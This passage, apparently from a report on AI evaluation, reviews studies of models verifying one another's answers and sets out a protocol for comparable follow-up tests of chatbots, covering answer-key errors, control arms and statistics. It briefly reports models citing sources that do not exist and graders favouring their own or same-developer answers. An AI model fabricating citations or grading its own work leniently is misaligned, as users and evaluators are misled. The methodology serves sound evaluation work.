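A verifier can catch some errors without knowing the subject, such as a wrong sign in a calculation or a step that doesn't follow, but it can't catch a factual error it shares with the model it is checking. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), 37 open models solved problems from nine sets and judged one another's solutions. The more a solver's solutions resembled the verifier's own, the more likely the verifier was to accept a wrong one. Verification improved accuracy most when the two models came from different families (separately developed lines of models) and least when a model checked itself.

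Self-checking adds so little partly because recent models already do it. Qwen3 models wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The benefit also depends on the subject. Checking a finished Sudoku grid is far easier than filling it in, but checking an answer to a GPQA question takes essentially the same knowledge as answering it.

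*Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models verifying answers to medical questions about images accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. The study hid who had written each answer and adjusted for how lenient each verifier was overall and how convincing each model's errors were.

This seems to favour a verifier from another company, but the benefit may be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If the first accepts a share p₁ of false claims, the second accepts p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, then

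share accepted by both = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each model accepts 15% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept about 2.3% of such claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 6.8%. A less similar second model that lowered the correlation to 0.26 would reduce this to 5.6%. A second model that made half as many errors, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce it to 4.5%.

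Gorbett and colleagues found those two correlations by averaging over pairs within a family and pairs across families, using 15 open models. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity rather than its written reply. Both models in a pair wrongly accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they didn't. With another way of reading the verdicts, the figures were 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. The models judged the same fixed claims, and errors may be more closely linked when one model judges another's argument.

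Experiments on other tasks also suggest that a model's ability matters at least as much as its family. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents written by Claude. A fresh copy of Claude and GPT-5.4, reviewing once each, found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh copies of Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, and a lightweight Google model was no better a reviewer than Claude. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested verifiers on difficult mathematics and found that Claude Sonnet 4 failed to identify errors made by the stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

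The strongest evidence for mixing models comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026). When GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked work against lists of requirements, their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Many errors came from a particular model's habits. GPT-5.4, for example, tended to treat optional conditions as compulsory. Models from different companies may share gaps in knowledge more than they share habits like these, so their errors could overlap more on expert-level questions.

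The Prover-Verifier results can't show how to choose a pair, because both the prover and the verifier change from row to row in the table. The highest likelihood ratio came from two GPT models, which is surprising if pairing different model families is decisive. The best result on Humanity's Last Exam came from a mixed pair, but that pair also contained the strongest models. A fair comparison would give the same prover's answers to several verifiers and keep the number of attempts fixed.

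### Questions that nobody has answered

Without an answer key, experts have to judge the accepted answers themselves. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *UQ* with 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They began with about three million unanswered questions and used rules based on age, views and votes to reduce these to 33,916. Language models then removed questions that seemed unclear, too easy or impossible to settle, leaving 7,685. Human reviewers chose the final 500, mostly in mathematics and science.

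Their automated validators accept or reject a finished answer, as a follow-up test does, but without asking its author any questions. The main validator first works out what question the answer seems to address and compares it with the real one, then looks for errors of fact and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It makes each judgement three times and rejects the answer if any one of them is unfavourable.

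Nie and colleagues first tried their validators on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, for which they had an answer key. Only 65 of the answers were right. The most precise validator, which required two models to agree, passed 40 answers, of which 16 were right. Passing raised the chance that an answer was right from 13% to 40%, a likelihood ratio of about 4.5, but the validator rejected three-quarters of the right answers. Its verdicts were correct 85.4% of the time, slightly less than the 87% that rejecting every answer would have scored.

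Simple validators also overrated answers from their own model and from other models by the same developer. The full sequence of checks, run with OpenAI's o3, removed most of this bias. The choice of validator could still affect which model ranked first, since four of the five answering models came first under at least one of the six validators.

At least one model's answer passed the main validator for 144 of the 500 unsolved questions. By September 2025, people, including some of the original askers, had checked answers to 91 of these questions and confirmed correct answers to 10. The success rate among the 144 would be 7% if none of the other 53 had a right answer, and 44% if all of them did. Nie and colleagues expect wrong answers to be overrepresented in the checked sample, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. A common fault was citing a source that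 doesn't exist. The validator had missed this, much as most of the NASA scientists did before they had a checklist.

In June 2026, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* still listed ten questions solved by models. GPT-5 had passed the validator on 88 questions, more than any other model, but none of its answers had been confirmed. It was also the newest OpenAI model on the list and has long since been replaced, so the total of ten reflects how slowly people check answers rather than how many of the questions current models could solve.

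## How to design a test whose results can be compared

Two follow-up tests are comparable if they differ in only one respect. Suppose one team gives Claude twenty chemistry questions with three follow-ups each, and another gives GPT twenty different questions with as many follow-ups as it likes. A difference in their results could come from the models, the questions or the questioners. The protocol below varies only what is being studied. It also includes control arms, versions of the test that change one element to see whether the result changes. The protocol requires questions with an answer key.

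### Writing the questions

Specialists write new questions for the test, because a model may have memorised published ones. Each question should have one short answer and contain everything needed to reach it. A second specialist in the same field then answers the question without seeing the writer's answer. If the two answers differ, a third specialist decides the correct answer or the team drops the question.

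Preparing the questions takes a lot of expert time. For *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a set of reasoning problems, 17 experts spent 945 hours to get 449 checked questions, or about two hours each. That time included work on rejected questions and checks on the reasoning behind each answer. At that rate, 120 questions would take about 250 hours.

Keeping only the questions that a strong model gets wrong, as Humanity's Last Exam did, raises the share of questions with a wrong answer key. Suppose 5 of every 100 draft questions have a wrong key, and a model correctly answers 80% of the other 95. Only 19 of those 95 are kept. A right answer doesn't match a wrong key, so most or all of the 5 faulty questions are kept too. If all 5 are, their share rises from 5% to about 21%. A safer way to set the difficulty is to try similar questions on several models beforehand, then keep every sound question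 in the final set, whether or not the models answer it correctly.

The questioner should not see the answer key, because their follow-up questions could then reveal the answers. The exception is a test condition in which a specialist asks the questions. The specialist may well know the answer, so the team has to record what they reveal.

Questions also have to stay private. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine national governments and the EU, recommends this to limit contamination.

 

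*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes one way to design a test whose results can be compared. Epoch AI has published only twelve of the 338 problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the unpublished problems, so anyone comparing OpenAI's models with other companies' should mention this access.

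When a question becomes public, the team retires it and writes a replacement. The new set may be harder or easier than the old one, so the team should run at least one model on both sets while that model is still available. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether next year's scores changed because of the models or the questions.

### Disputed answer keys

Expert review doesn't guarantee a correct answer key. When Epoch AI had a random sample of FrontierMath problems reviewed a second time, about 1 in 20 needed correction. In June 2026, it corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, which together made up 42% of the benchmark.

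Wrong answer keys can make a model look much worse than it is. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 502 questions from four physics benchmarks. The benchmarks' graders had rejected 250 of the answers. Physicists blamed the question or its key for 143 of those rejections, the grader for 95, and the model for only 12.

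One faulty question asked for an electron's time of flight but gave no distance or timing data. The answer key listed 33 nanoseconds, while the model answered that the time couldn't be worked out from the information given. On another question, the automatic grader wrongly gave the model no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), which equals the √6P/18 in the answer key.

The audit is good evidence that many of the rejections were mistaken, but it has weaknesses. The reviewers, who were PhD students, saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review before deciding, and either could have swayed them. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 cases and agreed on the cause in only 71% of them. But 34 of their 56 disagreements were about whether the question or the grader was at fault. Only 22 were about whether the model was at fault, so settling those differently could raise the number of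 model errors from 12 to at most 34.

The corrected scores are weaker evidence. On physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the team removed 86 of the 202 questions. The model had failed all 86 in the run that the reviewers audited. If it also scored zero on them in the main run, removing them would have raised its score to about 82%. The increase therefore depends on the reviewers being right that those questions were faulty. They didn't look for faulty questions among those the model had passed.

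On two other benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues avoided this problem by reviewing questions whether or not the model had passed them. They found faults in 30 of 50 questions on condensed matter physics and 21 of 56 research-level challenges. Only one specialist reviewed each question, but reviewers were told to outline a solution before reading the official one.

GPQA Diamond may have fewer faults. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used patterns in models' answers to look for errors in the answer key, and flagged 6 of 165 GPQA Diamond questions. On these, weaker models tended to guess, while stronger ones agreed on an answer that didn't match the key. Either the key is wrong or the question is well designed to make a wrong answer look right, and only a specialist could tell which.

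In a follow-up test, errors in the answer key distort the questioner's score as well as the model's. Suppose the key marks 30 of a model's 120 answers wrong, but 10 of those 30 are right. A questioner who correctly accepts those 10 will appear to have been fooled by 10 wrong answers.

After grading, the team should send some questions to a new specialist to check for faults. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of Humanity's Last Exam, allows for such a review when several strong models all fail a question. The specialist should also receive a random selection of questions that the models passed, without being told which ones those are. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) sorts faults into ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading errors, and these categories would be useful on the review form.

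### Running the conversation

Before the test, the team writes down the exact model version, the provider serving it, the reasoning setting, the tools, any standing instructions and the number of turns. Filan's missed setting and Alexander's custom instructions show how much these details can matter. NAAIMES adds that the same model can have materially different capabilities when served by different providers, and that answers can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness.

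To compare how models respond to ordinary users, the team gives each model the same prompts. To compare the best each model can do, the team may adapt the prompts to each one, using practice questions that don't count towards the result. NAAIMES recommends scoring all models the same way in both cases.

A script of four follow-ups might read:

1. "Please explain how you reached your answer."
2. "Which step are you least sure of?"
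3. "How could I check that step without relying on you?"
4. "Please state your final answer."

The questioner sends all four follow-up messages whether the first answer is right or wrong, so the model can't infer from them whether it matched the answer key. This also keeps the questioner from being tempted to stop at the first satisfying reply. In the third message, the questioner asks for a check, and then has a fixed time, such as twenty minutes, to carry it out with agreed sources. They accept or reject the final answer only after that.

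If questioners may write their own follow-ups, a specialist with the answer key should read each message afterwards and record any hints, separating messages that point to a doubtful step from those that supply a missing fact or give the answer. The specialist should do this without seeing the model's replies, because a message can look more like a hint to someone who knows it worked.

Other specialists grade the first and final answers separately. They see the answers in random order, without the dialogue, so they can't be influenced by a persuasive explanation in it or favour answers that came after a long discussion. If a model does the grading, the team should compare its grades with people's on a sample, especially because automated graders can give their own answers higher grades.

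### What each control arm rules out

A program saves the model's first answer and makes several copies of the conversation. Each copy continues differently as a separate arm of the test, so differences between these arms can't come from one starting with a better answer. The fresh-session and planted-error arms have to start new conversations.

| Arm | What happens | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
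| One-shot | The first answer stands | The model already had the right answer |
| Request to check | The questioner writes only "Please check your answer" | Any prompt to look again would have helped as much |
| Fresh session | The model answers the question again in a new conversation | The answer changed by chance |
| Scripted follow-ups | The questioner sends the four messages above | This is the main test |
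| Free expert follow-ups | A specialist asks whatever they like | The model lacked the knowledge to do better |
| Planted error | The model defends a wrong answer that the team has chosen | The questioner would have accepted almost anything |

The one-shot arm measures how often the chatbot is right without follow-ups, so the questioner isn't credited with those answers. Asking the chatbot only to check its answer is a stricter comparison. If that improves the answers as much as four follow-ups do, the content of the follow-ups probably made little difference.

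The fresh-session arm measures how much answers vary when nobody has questioned them. It resembles the null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise.

Having a specialist ask unscripted follow-up questions helps to explain why a model failed with scripted ones. If the specialist gets the right answer without giving a hint, the model had the knowledge and the script failed to bring it out. If the specialist has to give a hint, the knowledge may have come from the specialist. If both kinds of follow-up fail, that suggests the model lacks the knowledge, but another specialist might still succeed.

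The planted-error arm tests the questioner, not the model. It supplies many wrong answers, which a strong model may rarely give on its own. Real mistakes by other models work better than errors invented for the test, which can be easier to catch. The questioner receives planted and ordinary conversations in random order, without labels. In some conversations, the team should instruct the model to defend the right answer, using the same wording as for planted errors. Otherwise, questioners may learn to recognise planted errors from the instruction's effect on the model's style.

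People also remember questions, so no questioner should see the same one twice. One group of questioners can see the scripted version of the first 60 questions and the planted version of the rest, while a second group sees the reverse.

### A worked example with 120 questions

All the figures in this example are invented. A model answers 120 questions and gets 90 right at first, which is 75%. The standard error, a measure of how far such a score would typically vary from one set of questions to another, is

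√(0.75 × 0.25 / 120) = 0.040, or about 4 percentage points.

If a model scores 75% on a set of 120 questions, the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 8 points, either way, from 67% to 83%. A second model that scored 80% on a different set of 120 questions would not clearly be better.

The next table compares each arm with the first answers.

| Arm | Right at the end | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Change in points (95% interval) |
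|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 90 | – | – | – |
| Fresh session | 91 | 7 | 8 | +1 (−5 to 7) |
| Request to check | 96 | 3 | 9 | +5 (−1 to 11) |
| Scripted follow-ups | 99 | 4 | 13 | +7.5 (1 to 14) |
| Free expert follow-ups | 108 | 1 | 19 | +15 (8 to 22) |

These intervals come from a paired comparison, which looks at how the result changed on each question. With n questions, the change is (corrected − lost) / n, and its standard error is

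√[((corrected + lost) / n − change²) / n].

For the scripted follow-ups, the change is (13 − 4) / 120 = 0.075 with a standard error of 0.034, which gives an interval from 0.9 to 14.1 points. Treating 75% and 82.5% as scores from two unrelated sets of questions would give an interval from −3 to 18 points, which includes zero and so wouldn't show an improvement. Pairing the results by question narrows the interval because a question that is hard in one arm is usually hard in the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this method. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that pairing, combined with averaging over repeated answers, could detect differences several times smaller.

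The scripted follow-ups seem to have worked, but they should also be compared with simply asking the model to check its answer. Suppose the model answered 8 questions correctly only with the script and 5 only with the request to check. The script's advantage is 3 questions, or 2.5 percentage points, with an interval from −3 to 8, so we can't conclude from this test that the script worked better. It would take about 660 questions to narrow that interval to 2.5 points either way.

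The result changed on 15 questions in the fresh sessions and on 17 with the script. In the fresh sessions, about as many answers became wrong as became right, whereas most of the changes with the script were corrections. Suppose the log shows that 13 of the 19 corrections in the expert arm followed a hint. The other 6 would be better evidence of what the model knew.

With this many comparisons, one may look impressive by chance. The team should choose in advance its main comparison and the smallest difference that would matter in practice. NAAIMES describes such preregistration as best practice.

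Asking each question five times gives 600 answers, but they don't count as 600 separate questions. Counting them as separate would shrink the interval to 3.5 points either way. If the results of repeated attempts at the same question have a correlation of 0.8, the correct interval is about 7 points either way. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, cites work showing that correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as the naive ones. The simplest solution is to average the five results for each question before calculating anything else.

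The questioner's verdicts give the likelihood ratio. Suppose questioners accept 84 of the 99 right final answers in the scripted arm (85%) and 42 of the 120 wrong ones in the planted-error arm (35%). The likelihood ratio of acceptance is

0.85 / 0.35 = 2.4, with a 95% interval from about 1.9 to 3.1.

The scripted arm also ended with 21 wrong answers that nobody planted. If questioners accepted 11 of them (52%), the ratio for genuine mistakes is only 1.6, with an interval from about 1.1 to 2.5. The gap between the two acceptance rates could be due to chance.

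Before the verdict, a final answer had an 82.5% chance of being right. Acceptance would raise this to 92% using the ratio from the planted errors, or to 88% using the ratio from genuine mistakes. A cautious team would publish both figures and rely on the lower one when advising ordinary users. The planted errors are more useful for comparing questioners, because every questioner can face the same number and kind of wrong answers.

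### What oral examinations of people can teach

Teachers face a similar problem when they want to know whether a student who hands in polished work understands it. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes oral exams in which AI voice agents questioned 73 students, in two groups, from a New York University course. One agent confirmed the student's identity, another asked about the student's own project, and a third discussed a business case from the course.

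Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 then graded each transcript from 0 to 4 on five criteria. They graded independently at first, then read one another's reasons and revised their marks. Claude combined the results into a final grade.

With the first group, the agent asked two or more separate questions at once in 31% of the turns where it asked anything. Instructions in the prompt didn't stop this, but a program that detected such turns and requested a single question reduced the figure to 11% for the second group. When students in the first group asked the agent to repeat a question, it often changed the meaning by rewording the question.

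The agent was also bad at choosing at random. It had to pick one of eight cases, but it picked the same one in 6 of the first 7 exams. After the researchers removed that case, it picked another in 14 of the next 22. A program chose the cases for the second group, and no case came up in more than 8 of 37 exams.

If a message in a follow-up test contains three questions, graders can't tell which one prompted a correction, and rewording a follow-up changes the test. A program should therefore send the scripted messages and assign questions to experimental conditions, even if a model writes the unscripted follow-ups.

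Longer exams didn't receive higher grades. The shortest exam in the first group took nine minutes and received the highest mark. The correlation between length and score was close to zero (−0.09) in the first group and −0.30 in the second. Similarly, a long conversation with a chatbot doesn't prove that the test was thorough.

After the graders read one another's reasons, the share of marks on which all three agreed rose from 29% to 74% in the first group and from 49% to 86% in the second. But Ipeirotis and Rizakos can't rule out that the models simply moved their marks towards one another's. Gemini also remained more lenient than Claude, by about one point out of 20 in the first group. In a follow-up test, the team should measure agreement before the graders confer, then resolve the disagreements.

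Agreement among graders doesn't show that the grades were right. The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded the first group. The instructor's grades were closest to Gemini's, but after reading the evidence given by the stricter models, the instructor accepted most of their lower marks. The comparison was informal, and no experts regraded the exams without seeing the models' marks.

The exams were cheap. The voice agent's subscription cost $99 a month, and grading cost about $0.29 per exam for the first group and $0.96 for the second. Without the subscription's allowance, a 30-minute exam would cost about $3.40. Two human graders would have cost about $750 for 36 students, or $21 per student. Writing an exam and its marking scheme took four to eight hours. A test that asks a chatbot follow-up questions doesn't need a voice agent, so most of its cost is likely to be the specialists'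 time.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that in an oral exam, a student who has only rehearsed an answer will struggle after one or two follow-ups. This reasoning applies less well to chatbots, because a language model can easily produce a fluent defence of a wrong answer, so doing well under questioning is weaker evidence of understanding. However, an examiner can easily copy a conversation with a chatbot after the first answer and try a different follow-up on each copy, which is impossible with a student.

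### Scripted or free follow-ups

Some students in the second group thought it unfair that the questions adapted to each person, because they wanted everyone to face the same difficulty. The same objection applies to comparing models. If a questioner presses one model on a difficult step and asks another for a definition, the results partly reflect the questioner's choices.

A script avoids this, but it can miss errors that its writers didn't foresee. None of the four messages above would have led anyone to check the accents in Filan's Greek exercise, while someone who knew Greek could have asked about them immediately. Experts without a script also overlook things. The NASA scientists overlooked invented citations until they had a checklist, and a script can likewise include a routine question about sources.

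A good compromise is for the questioner to ask the scripted questions first and then ask freely in the same conversation. The team records the answer and the verdict after each part. The script comes first because free questions could affect the replies to it. The team compares models on the scripted part and uses the free part to find out what the script missed. If the free questions keep exposing the same kind of error, the team can add a question about it to the next edition of the script.

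Questioners can also choose from a fixed list of perhaps fifteen follow-ups. This lets them respond to each answer, and the team can count which follow-ups they used. It also makes conversations more similar, although a skilled questioner will still choose better follow-ups.

When questioners can choose what to say, each of them should question every model. If one person questions Claude and another questions GPT, nobody can tell whether a difference in the results comes from the models or the people. For the same reason, results from two versions of an automated questioner aren't directly comparable.

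### What to report

Existing guidance covers much of what readers need. *CHART Checklist*, for studies of chatbots that give health advice, asks researchers to state how they reached the model, when and where they queried it, and whether they used separate chat sessions. A follow-up test also has to account for the questioner. A report should state:

- the model version, provider, dates, reasoning setting, tools and any standing instructions
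- who wrote the questions, who confirmed the key, which questions the team corrected or dropped, and who had access to them beforehand
- the exact wording of the scripted follow-ups, the number of turns and the stopping rule
- what the questioners knew about the subject and the key, and which sources they could use
- every hint, and how many corrections followed one
- first and final accuracy for each arm, with the numbers of right answers lost and wrong answers corrected
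- how often questioners accepted right answers, genuine mistakes and planted errors, with 95% intervals
- what the team decided in advance, what it changed later, and how many conversations it discarded and why
- where to find the full transcripts, or how an outside reviewer can inspect them if the questions are private
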